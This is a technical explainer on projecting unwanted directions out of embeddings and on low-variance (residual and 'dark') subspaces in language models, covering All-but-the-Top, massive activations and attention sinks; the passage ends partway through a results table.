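# Removing unwanted directions from neural network embeddings, and the use of low-variance (residual) subspaces

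## Embeddings, variance and projection

An embedding is the list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input such as a word, a sentence or a photograph. The list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. Standard published word vectors have 300 dimensions. The small version of GPT-2, an early language model, computes 768 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the larger Mistral 7B computes 4,096. Vectors from a network's inner layers are also called activations.

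Researchers often want to remove information from an embedding, such as a person's gender or the background of a photograph. They usually use projection, which removes the embedding's component along chosen directions and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. Other researchers identify and use the residual subspace, which consists of directions along which embeddings hardly vary. Both approaches require only a little linear algebra.

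### Concepts as directions

A concept such as gender rarely corresponds to a single coordinate of an embedding. More often it corresponds to a direction, a vector of length one that can combine all the coordinates, and an embedding's component along that direction is a single number. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors. "King" minus "queen" is roughly equal to "man" minus "woman", so adding one fixed vector to a male word's embedding roughly gives the embedding of its female counterpart. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) names this 2013 finding as a likely reason the idea of concepts as directions became popular, but also shows that the arithmetic is unreliable. GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

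Another way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a concept from an embedding. The probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the example of a probe for output language, where the log-odds that a model will answer in French are a linear function of the embedding. The probe's weights then serve as the English–French direction.

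A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on how the researcher defines the concept. Lee and colleagues describe probes on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified discs as white or black reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "my disc" or "your disc" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The model's activations contained the information, but encoded it by whose disc it was rather than by colour. Even high accuracy does not establish whether the network uses the information a probe finds.

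Some concepts have no single direction. The survey's counterexamples include days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle. If the seven days sit evenly around a perfect circle, deleting the component at right angles to Monday merges Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. Monday and the three pairs can still be told apart. Erasing the day completely requires removing both dimensions of the circle's plane.

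### Variance and the residual subspace

Directions can also come from the embeddings alone, with no concept in view. Take N embeddings x₁, …, x_N of dimension d, with mean μ. Their covariance matrix is

C = (1/N) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

a d-by-d table with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere. The variance of the embeddings along any unit vector u is uᵀCu. An eigenvector of C is a direction that the matrix only stretches, so that Cu = λu, and the stretching factor λ, its eigenvalue, equals the variance along u. Every covariance matrix has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors. Sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, these are the principal components.

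The four points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) illustrate this. Each coordinate has variance 5, and the covariance between them is 4. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix lie along the two diagonals, with variance 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling one. The variances of the separate coordinates don't reveal this difference because they are equal.

The principal subspace is the span of the first k eigenvectors, and the residual subspace is the span of the other d − k. The choice of k is a judgement. Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, make this choice explicit by calling a subspace "α-residual" if it holds at most a fraction α of the total variance. They also prove that the last d − k principal components hold the least variance of any subspace of that dimension. The total variance is fixed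 and the first k components capture as much of it as any k directions can, so the remainder is as small as possible.

Embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. If the variance were spread equally, each of GPT-2's 768 directions would hold about 0.13% of it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models lies along one direction, and attributes this to a few abnormally large values at particular coordinates and tokens.

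Whitening rescales embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. It divides each component in the eigenvector coordinates by its standard deviation, √λ. This enlarges low-variance directions relative to high-variance ones, along with any noise they contain.

### Projection

Put the k directions to delete, perpendicular to one another and each of length one, into the columns of a matrix U. The orthogonal projector is

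P = I − UUᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Read from right to left, Uᵀx measures the embedding's components along the unwanted directions, U turns those numbers back into a vector, and the subtraction takes that vector away.

Take the single direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the embedding x = (2, 1, 5). The component along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Twice u is (1.2, 1.6, 0), and subtracting it leaves

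Px = (0.8, −0.6, 5).

The component of this new vector along u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The first two coordinates changed and the third did not, because u is nonzero only in the first two. Applying P again changes nothing. The projection cannot be undone, because P maps every point on the line through x in the direction u to the same point. The result still has three coordinates but lies in the plane perpendicular to u.

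Delisle and Tan used the one-column case of this operation to check sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's activations from a few learned directions at a time. On the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, the rebuilt activations accounted for 99.96% of the variance. After the projector removed the dominant direction, they failed to account for 33.0% of the remaining variance, so the original score had mostly measured how well the autoencoder reproduced that one direction.

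The null space of a matrix W is the set of vectors x for which Wx = 0. If W holds a classifier's weights, adding a vector from the null space to an embedding cannot change the classifier's output. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier demonstration in which researchers drastically altered images while keeping the change in the embedding inside the null space, and the network still classified the altered images with high confidence. Projecting embeddings onto the null space also disables the classifier. In the worked example, a classifier with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives x a score of 2 and Px a score of 0.

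An oblique projection moves points onto a plane at a slant instead of perpendicularly. Sliding x along (1, 0.5, 0) until the classifier's score reaches zero gives (0, 0, 5), which lies in the same plane as Px but farther from x. For a fixed plane, the perpendicular projection moves each point the least. But *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) points out that removing a concept fixes only the directions that must go to zero and leaves the choice of plane free, so an oblique projection onto a well-chosen plane can disturb the embeddings less on average.

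### Three meanings of "residual"

The residual subspace is the low-variance tail of a particular set of embeddings, so it depends on the data. Embeddings of legal contracts and embeddings of chat messages from the same network can have different tails.

Some authors also use "residual" for whatever is left after they remove a concept. That space is very different from a low-variance subspace, because deleting one gender direction from a 768-dimensional embedding leaves 767 dimensions, usually including most of the high-variance ones. Kuznetsov and colleagues, who wanted to detect machine-written text on unfamiliar topics, use the word both for low-variance subspaces and for what remains after they drop coordinates, parts of the network or a grammatical concept. Splitting the space by variance did not significantly change their results. Dropping selected coordinates of BERT, a language model,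 raised average accuracy on other topics from 82.4% to 92.1%, although they had used two of the three topics in that test to select the coordinates.

The residual stream is different from the residual subspace. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer reads a running vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Different layers can write to different subspaces of the stream, and what they write stays there until a later layer cancels it. The stream therefore carries everything that passes from layer to layer, including the strong directions. Delisle and Tan measured their lopsided variances in the residual stream. Like any other set of vectors, it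 has both a principal subspace and a residual subspace.

### Variance is not importance

Whether the low-variance tail is noise depends on what the next part of the network does with it, and the covariance matrix contains no information about that.

Suppose embeddings have three components, already measured along the eigenvectors, with variances 100, 4 and 0.25. The next layer computes one output from them using readout weights 0.1, 0 and 4:

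y = 0.1z₁ + 0z₂ + 4z₃.

Components along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated, so their contributions to the variance of y add up. Each contribution is the component's variance times the square of its weight.

| Direction | Variance | Share of embedding variance | Readout weight | Contribution to output variance | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95.92% | 0.1 | 1 | 20% |
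| 2 | 4 | 3.84% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.24% | 4 | 4 | 80% |

Direction 3 holds 0.24% of the embedding variance but supplies 80% of the output variance. Compressing these embeddings by dropping it would keep 99.76% of the embedding variance but lose most of the output variance. Dropping direction 1 instead would discard nearly 96% of the embedding variance but only 20% of the output variance.

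The residual subspace depends on the data and the null space on the readout's weights, so the two need not coincide. Direction 2, for example, has no effect on the readout and so lies in the null space, but the embeddings vary sixteen times as much along it as along direction 3.

Whitening makes the comparison easy to see. It divides the three components by 10, 2 and 0.5. To keep y the same, the weights must be multiplied by the same numbers, which makes them 1, 0 and 2. The squares of these new weights are the contributions in the table.

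*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) gives the general rule as importance = variance × sensitivity, where sensitivity is how strongly the output responds to a change along the direction. Here, sensitivity is the squared weight. Variance and importance also differ in real language models. Keeping only about 95% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layers raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 47 to 3,441. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the direction that carries the prediction is nearly at right angles to the high-variance axes.

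The arithmetic measures how much a direction changes the output, not whether the change is useful. If direction 3 encoded the background of a photograph, its 80% figure would be a reason to delete it. The ranking also depends on the readout's weights, so another layer with different weights could reverse it.

### What people do with these subspaces

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that word vectors share a large common mean, and that after subtracting it, much of the remaining variance lies in about 8 of 300 dimensions. They remove the mean and then the few strongest directions, reasoning that what all words share does little to distinguish them. This is the opposite of ordinary compression, which discards the weak directions.

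Other methods remove the directions that encode a concept, whatever their variance. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier to predict the concept, project the embeddings onto its null space, train a new classifier on the result and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common answer. The main danger is removing useful information along with the concept. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, give the example of training photographs in which cows stand on grass and penguins on snow. A classifier for "grass" may well rely on horns, and projecting out its direction then also removes information that helps identify cows.

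The lowest-variance directions can also be used to edit a layer with little effect on its existing behavior. Suppose an engineer wants to add a correction D to the layer's weight matrix W. Let P be the projector that removes the principal subspace of the layer's usual inputs, and add DP instead of D. The output for an input x becomes Wx + DPx. If x lies in the principal subspace, Px is zero and the output does not change. Real inputs lie slightly outside that subspace, and the disturbance grows with the size of D and the length of Px. The subspace must capture variation around zero rather than around the average, because the matrix multiplies the whole input, including its mean.

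Wang and colleagues measure the length of an embedding's component in the residual subspace, which is spanned by the weakest directions, and treat a large value as a sign that the input is unlike the training data. In the three-direction example, with the mean at zero, an embedding of (10, 2, 0.5) is one standard deviation from the mean in every direction. Changing it to (10, 2, 3) increases its total length by only 4%, from 10.2 to 10.6, but puts its third component six standard deviations from the mean.

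## Removing the strongest directions from word and text embeddings

Mu and Viswanath deleted the strongest directions from word vectors and kept only the residual subspace, which usually made the vectors match human judgments of meaning better. The same operation improves modern text embeddings only slightly or not at all, and it can do great damage inside a running language model.

### All-but-the-Top

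The 2017 method, All-but-the-Top, needs only a list of d-dimensional word vectors v(w). It has three steps:

1. Average all the vectors to get μ, and subtract it from each one: ṽ(w) = v(w) − μ.
2. Find the principal components u₁, …, u_d of the centred vectors.
3. Subtract the first D components: v′(w) = ṽ(w) − Σᵢ₌₁ᴰ (uᵢᵀṽ(w)) uᵢ.

Step 3 applies the projector I − UUᵀ, where the columns of U are the top D components. The only setting is D. Mu and Viswanath suggest about d/100, or three components for standard 300-dimensional vectors. In their main tests, they removed three components from the word2vec vectors trained on Google News and two from GloVe.

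Most of the tests use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Word-similarity tests compare these cosines with human ratings of word pairs. For sentences, Mu and Viswanath averaged the vectors of the words in each sentence and compared the averages. The similarity scores below are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the analogy scores are percentages of correct answers.

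| Test | word2vec before | word2vec after | GloVe before | GloVe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity: RG65 | 76.08 | 78.34 | 76.96 | 74.36 |
| Word similarity: rare words | 53.74 | 54.33 | 46.41 | 52.04 |
| Word similarity: SimLex-999 | 44.20 | 45.10 | 40.83 | 44.97 |
| Sentence similarity, all datasets | 60.88 | 61.45 | 49.19 | 56.76 |
| Analogies | 72.93 | 73.44 | 76.89 | 77.15 |

Scores improved in 13 of 14 cases across seven word-similarity datasets and both sets of vectors, word2vec and GloVe. Only GloVe's score on RG65 fell, by 2.6 points. GloVe gained far more than word2vec, especially on sentences (7.6 points against 0.6). Analogy scores barely changed. Mu and Viswanath suggest that this is because solving an analogy involves subtracting one word vector from another, which already cancels much of what the words share.

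They also gave the processed vectors to neural text classifiers and reported higher accuracy in 34 of 40 cases. This is weaker evidence, since they varied D from 0 to 4 and reported the best result, which may have given the processed vectors several chances to score higher than the originals.

*A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings* (Arora, Liang and Ma, 2017) applies a similar idea to whole sentences. It computes the strongest direction from the sentences in a dataset and projects it out. Mu and Viswanath point out that this direction depends on the dataset. For a collection of headlines, it may encode what news articles have in common. All-but-the-Top instead computes its directions once, from the whole vocabulary.

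### Why removal helps

A large shared component can swamp the differences that matter. Suppose the first coordinate of a word vector records how common the word is, and the other two record its meaning. Take a common word a = (6, 2, 1), an unrelated common word b = (6, −1, 2), and a rare synonym of the first word, c = (1, 2, 1). Then

cos(a, b) = (36 − 2 + 2) / (√41 · √41) ≈ 0.88

cos(a, c) = (6 + 4 + 1) / (√41 · √6) ≈ 0.70

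The unrelated word scores higher than the synonym. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (2, 1) for both a and c, and (−1, 2) for b. The cosine between a and b falls to 0, and the cosine between a and c rises to 1.

Subtracting the mean alone wouldn't fix this, because it would shift all three first coordinates by the same amount and leave the gap between common and rare words unchanged. Real word vectors resemble the example. Mu and Viswanath found that the top two components encode word frequency to a significant degree. The mean is also large. In GloVe its length is 3.15, while word vectors have an average length of 8.30.

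Their more formal argument concerns how evenly the vectors spread around the origin. For any unit vector c, they add up exp(cᵀv(w)) over the vocabulary and call the total Z(c). If the vectors spread evenly, Z(c) is about the same for every c. Expanding the exponential gives

Z(c) ≈ |V| + Σ cᵀv(w) + ½ Σ (cᵀv(w))²,

where |V| is the number of words. The second term is zero for every c if the mean is zero, which step 1 guarantees. The third term is the same for every c if the variance is equal in all directions, and deleting the top components removes the largest inequalities. The ratio of the smallest Z to the largest rose from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe and from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec. The vectors with the less even spread were also the ones that gained more. But if evenness were all that mattered, whitening should work better still, and later tests on text embeddings found that it doesn't.

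Some recent large language models still have lopsided token embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) examines six recent models and reports that the imbalance in GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times that of the next most lopsided model.

### Massive activations

The inner layers of transformers often have an even more dominant direction, for a different reason. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) compared token embeddings in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99 between the first tokens of different texts, compared with 0.623 between tokens in other positions.

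In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) traced such patterns to a few extremely large values. They call a value in a token's vector a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median size. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of the layer's roughly 40,000 values were massive. These massive activations occurred at two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 they appear only on the first token, while in Mistral 7B they also appear on punctuation and on words with little meaning of their own, such as "and".

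Massive activations hardly depend on the input, but the model needs them. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%, so they act like constants built into the model. The tokens that carry them also receive a large share of the model's attention, a pattern known as attention sinks.

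*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks write the huge values called massive activations, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and one or a few late blocks cancel them. The early blocks are mainly feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. When the input to one of these blocks is close to a particular direction, the block's output grows with the square of the input's component along that direction. Changes to the model's design can suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text.

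A few such values can dominate the covariance matrix. Suppose one token in a hundred has the value 1,000 at some coordinate and every other token has 0 there. The variance of that coordinate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000² = 9,900. If a thousand other coordinates each have variance 0.1, they contribute only 100 in total, so 99% of the variance lies along the direction of the coordinate with the large values.

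Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for squared lengths measured from zero in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector, and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Along the first token's direction, that token contributes M and the others contribute αR, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely they line up with it. The strongest direction has the largest total, so its total is at least M + αR. When M is much larger than R, nearly all the squared length lies along one direction. When they deleted the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, that token's length stayed within twice that of other tokens, and the dominant direction didn't form.

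Delisle and Tan measured how much of the variance in a middle layer depends on the first position. They computed the first principal component over all tokens, then again without the first token of each text.

| Model | First component's share, all tokens | Share without first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.59% | 2.85% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.41% | 88.16% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.87% | 99.68% |
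| Gemma-2-2B | 76.52% | 66.73% |

In GPT-2, the first positions made up at most 1.3% of the tokens but accounted for almost all of the top direction's dominance. A claim that "97% of GPT-2's variance lies along one direction" therefore mostly describes one token per text. In Pythia-160M and Qwen-2.5-7B, the variance stays concentrated without the first positions, presumably because these models have massive activations on later tokens too. The result also depends on how the text is formatted. Llama normally receives a special marker at the start of each text. Without that marker, its first component still held 91.25% of the variance after Delisle and Tan left out the first position.

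This direction also differs from the frequency directions in word vectors. In eight language models, Delisle and Tan found that a linear regression on the first component explained at most 1.4% of the variation in the logarithm of token frequency, while the rest of the activation explained more than 91%. However, the size of the component in Pythia-1.4B still had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with frequency.

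### Deleting top components from a running model

All-but-the-Top edits finished vectors, which changes only how they compare with one another. Inside a language model, later layers also use the edited vectors. Delisle and Tan removed all variation along the first direction by replacing every token's component along it with the overall average. Perplexity, calculated from their reported losses, rose from 51 to 113 for GPT-2, from 13 to 100 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 13 to about 4,600 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Deleting a random direction had almost no effect.

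They then used a separate average for each position in the text. GPT-2 and Llama returned almost to their original perplexity. In these two models, the component carries very little information about the particular text, but later layers rely on its usual value at the first token. Qwen's perplexity recovered only to 85, which is consistent with massive activations at positions that change from text to text.

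Other top components affect how a model words its answers. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, studied LLaMA-2-7B-Chat at layer 12, one of the places where its activations change most from one layer to the next. They gave it multiple-choice commonsense questions, computed the principal components of the activations at the last token of each prompt, removed the strongest ones and let the model continue.

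Removing one component mostly changed the format. The model dropped introductions such as "Sure! Here is the response" and answered directly. The meaning stayed the same in 87% of answers. In another count, 62% of answers changed in their template, 21% changed in other wording, and 17% stayed identical. When three components were removed, the model went through the options one by one and gave a reason for or against each. Liu and colleagues conclude that the second and third components help the model turn its reasoning into a conclusion. Removing ten components changed little more than the phrasing, and removing more than ten gradually made the reasons worse. The same edits at layers 6 and 20 did not affect the final answers.

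The 87% figure supports the claim about format fairly well, but only for one model and one set of questions. The interpretation of the second and third components is more speculative because it rests largely on example answers. The damage was far milder than in Delisle and Tan's experiment, probably because Liu and colleagues used only the last token of each prompt. This excluded the huge values on the first token from their calculation, so the first component was a different direction in the two studies.

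### Tests on modern text-embedding models

Text-embedding models turn a whole sentence or document into one vector, for uses such as search. These vectors often have a large mean. If every embedding has length one, the average cosine between two independently chosen texts is exactly ‖μ‖², the squared length of the mean. With a mean of length 0.85, unrelated texts have an average cosine of about 0.72.

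*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, had this problem with its embeddings of papers, where the median cosine between two papers was 0.833. Subtracting the mean, deleting the top component and rescaling each coordinate lowered the median to −0.010. Subtracting the mean already makes the average dot product between vectors zero, so a median cosine near zero is almost guaranteed, although the study attributes the drop to deleting the component. The drop is therefore weak evidence that similar papers are now easier to find.

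In *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) estimated the mean and principal components from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences and tested five models on 333 to 462 tasks each. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points, after All-but-the-Top (removing one, two or three components) and after whitening.

| Model | Length of mean | One removed | Two removed | Three removed | Whitening |
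|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.56 | +0.71 | +0.58 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.87 | +0.92 | +0.78 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.26 | +0.10 | +0.14 | −1.79 |
| Nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.07 | +0.06 | −0.04 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

The gains are all below one point, much smaller than GloVe's on sentences. MiniLM, which has a small mean, got slightly worse. Whitening hurt every model. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the unevenness is useful, for example because it keeps groups of similar texts together.

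Most of the benefit may come from removing the mean. When Ren and colleagues projected out only the mean's direction, the scores came within 0.18 points of All-but-the-Top with one component removed. The two methods delete quite different directions, since the cosine between the mean and the first component of the centred embeddings was below 0.1 in three of the five models. Ren and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that deleting the extra component contributes very little.

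In a larger test of 38 models, projecting out the mean's direction clearly improved classification in 29 and clearly harmed it in none. Search improved in 22 models and got worse in four, two from the Sentence-T5 family and two from Granite. By one measure, five Snowflake models accounted for about 80% of the total improvement in search. Ren and colleagues had added models with large means after seeing that these benefited most, so a typical model would probably gain less.

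### Nuisance or content

Whether a strong direction is a nuisance depends on the task. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) describes embeddings of Swiss court summaries in German and French whose first component separates the two languages. Someone looking for similar cases would want to delete that component, but someone sorting documents by language would need it.

Mixed-language collections provide some of the best cases for removal. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) reports that removing a few dominant components helps particularly on tasks that span languages. *Steering beyond Language* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead finds the directions along which translations of the same sentence differ. Deleting these directions inside Llama 2 7B raised one embedding method's average score from 43.8 to 51.1. Translations share the same meaning, so there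 is reason to treat the directions that separate them as unwanted, whereas high variance alone doesn't show that a direction is unwanted.

The strongest directions were worth keeping in a test on documents about companies' environmental and social records. *Benchmarking Embedding Models for ESG Data* (2026) kept only the leading principal components, as few as 16, and search quality held steady or improved for nearly all the models. The score for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which normally uses 1,536 dimensions, rose from 0.9643 to 0.9803 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Scores this close to the maximum make harm hard to detect. The result is compatible with Ren and colleagues' findings, because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the mean. The test may therefore have discarded the component that all the documents shared while keeping the strongest differences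 between them.

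## Deleting the weakest directions of a language model

Compression usually keeps a model's strongest directions and discards the weakest, on the assumption that the weak ones hold little of use. Experiments on language models show that this can fail badly. The outcome also depends on whether directions are ranked by how strongly the model's weights respond to them or by how much the activations vary along them, because the two rankings put different directions at the bottom.

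### Ranking directions by the weights

At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix W turns the final residual-stream vector h into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probability of each possible next token. In Llama 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model from Meta, h has 5,120 dimensions and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, ranked directions by the singular value decomposition of this matrix, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in embedding space, the columns of U are perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … in the space of logits, and Σ holds one singular value σᵢ for each pair. Applied to h, the matrix gives

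Wh = σ₁(v₁ᵀh)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀh)u₂ + …

The unembedding matrix multiplies the component of h along each right singular vector vᵢ by the singular value σᵢ. A direction with a small singular value therefore has little effect on the logits unless h has a large component along it. Suppose two directions have singular values 10 and 0.1, and h has components 1 and 50 along them and none along any other direction. Their contributions to the logits have lengths 10 and 5. The second direction accounts for 99.96% of the squared length of h but only 20% of the squared length of the logits.

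The columns of V are the eigenvectors of WᵀW, which is computed from the weights alone, whereas principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the covariance matrix of the activations. A direction can therefore come last in one ranking and first in the other.

Cancedda sorted the 5,120 directions by singular value and divided them into 20 bands of 256. The last band, the 5% with the smallest singular values, is the "dark" subspace, named by analogy with dark matter. Cancedda originally guessed that a model might store long-range information there, where it would hardly disturb the prediction of the next token. If the dark directions were unused, deleting them would leave the predictions unchanged.

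### Spectral filters

Cancedda tested this on 405 English web prompts with 13,268 tokens in total, using three kinds of filter:

- **Φₖ** keeps bands 1 to k and deletes the rest. Φ₁₉ deletes only the dark band.
- **Ψₖ** is milder. It also uses the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors at the start of the model, and subtracts only what remains after projecting onto the tails of both matrices in turn.
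- **Ωₖ** keeps bands 1 to k and also the dark band, deleting the bands in between.

The filters act either on the output of a single feed-forward block or on the whole residual stream after a layer. The loss measures the damage they do. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and perplexity is e raised to the loss.

Filtering the feed-forward block did far more damage in layers 0 and 3 than in any other layer. In layer 3, the loss stayed high even when the Φ filter kept 95% of the directions. It recovered only when the filter also kept the weakest 5%, which carried the part of the block's output that mattered most.

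### Attention sinks

For each token, an attention head scores that token and the ones before it, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to sum the tokens' "value" vectors. The weights must add up to 1 even when none of these tokens is relevant. An attention sink is a token that absorbs the surplus attention while contributing almost nothing to the sum.

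Suppose the sink has a score of 6 and a value vector of zero, and ten other tokens have scores of 0. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the sink gets 403/413, or about 98%, of the attention. The head then outputs only 2.4% of the average of the other tokens' value vectors. Without the sink, it would output the full average, which is about 41 times as large. If a relevant token with a score of 10 appears, that token gets 98% of the attention and the head works normally.

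*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation. Sinks did not form in models where one attention score could rise without lowering the others.

Llama 2's attention sink is the special marker at the start of every text. In the 13B model, the feed-forward block in layer 3 creates the sink by adding a very long, almost entirely dark vector to the marker's residual stream. Heads in the middle layers direct their surplus attention to the marker. The last few layers erase the vector and replace it with a prediction of the text's first word.

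The dark subspace suits this purpose because what attention heads copy from it has little direct effect on the logits. The huge values in this vector are the massive activations described earlier. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented these activations from forming in Llama 3 8B, the share of heads using the marker as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero.

### Finding where the damage occurs

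Deleting the dark band changes every token, so the filter experiments alone don't show that the sink is responsible. Cancedda separated the first token from the rest by exchanging a text's filtered components with those of another text at the same layer and position, instead of deleting them.

The swap leaves the first token unchanged. In these models, each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones, so a marker that begins every text has the same vector each time. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) confirms this for Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, where the length of the first token's vector did not vary across eight prompts.

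With the swap, restoring the last 5% no longer suddenly improved the loss. The sudden improvement returned when Cancedda instead filtered only the first token, so the damage came mainly from destroying the sink.

The Ω filter builds on this result. Ω₁₄ deletes bands 15 to 19 (25% of all directions) but keeps the dark band. Applying it after layer 12 of the 13B model raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Perplexity rose from about 11.8 to 15.5, so the deleted directions still contributed to the model's predictions. Cancedda suggests that such filters could lead to a compression method, but deleting directions after one layer doesn't show how much damage would accumulate if the same directions were deleted after every layer.

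Generated text shows a similar contrast. With 10% of directions filtered after layer 3, the model produced strings of repeated letters and numbers under the Ψ filter, but a normal paragraph about grizzly bears under the Ω filter. Cancedda suggests that attention heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens. However, deleting a random 10% of directions at the same layer also made the model repeat itself, so this layer is sensitive to deletions in general.

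In Llama 2 7B, the layer-1 feed-forward block creates the sink, while in the 70B model, blocks in layers 2 and 8 build it in two stages. The resulting vector in the 70B model is dark to the unembedding matrix but not to the embedding matrix, so even two weight matrices in the same model can have different tails.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the attention sink in the small GPT-2 to the vector that marks the first position. When they replaced it with the vector for the second position, the average attention on the first token fell from 56% to 2%. Blanking the token itself had almost no effect. Other models have sinks even though they lack such position vectors, so removing the same component from each model would not have the same effect.

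*House of Cards* (2024) found no sink in the first eight layers of Gemma 2, although sinks had appeared within those layers in Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3. *The Curious Case of the BOS Token* (Dial, 2025) found that the massive activation in Gemma 2 2B grows gradually through all the layers, which may explain the difference.

Cancedda also noticed other tokens that receive attention from many later tokens. From about layer 13 of the 13B model, these tokens had unusually large dark components, but their vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions to the first token's. It remained unclear whether they were additional sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identifies additional sinks in larger DeepSeek and Qwen models whose vectors point in a similar direction to the first token's. Some of them behave like ordinary tokens until layer 22 and then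 become sinks.

### The dark subspace beyond the first token

Cancedda concluded that the dark subspace exists mainly to support the sink. A later test on newer models shows that the subspace is also important at other tokens, although average loss mostly doesn't reflect this.

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, studied Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They defined the dark subspace as the weakest 205 of 4,096 directions and always left the first token untouched. In one experiment, each text was a sequence of 64 random tokens repeated once, so a working model can predict the second half by copying the first. They swapped the dark components between texts across four consecutive layers. In Qwen, copying accuracy fell almost to zero for most early and middle layers, while the drop in Llama was smaller. On ordinary text, the same swaps mostly left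 the loss close to normal and below that of a smaller model.

They then tested whether models followed a passage that contradicted their memory, such as one naming Gyanendra of Nepal as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee. For comparison, they asked yes-or-no factual questions without a passage. This time they shuffled the dark components among the tokens of each text in layers 20 to 23.

As a control, they shuffled enough directions from the middle of the unembedding spectrum to raise the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. This took 2,648 directions in Qwen and 1,046 in Llama, compared with 205 dark directions. The table gives the share of cases in which the model assigned the target answer a higher probability than the alternative. The target is the passage's answer in the first two rows and the correct answer in the rest.

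| Test | Qwen: intact | Qwen: middle shuffled | Qwen: dark shuffled | Llama: intact | Llama: middle shuffled | Llama: dark shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered passages, NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Altered passages, ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
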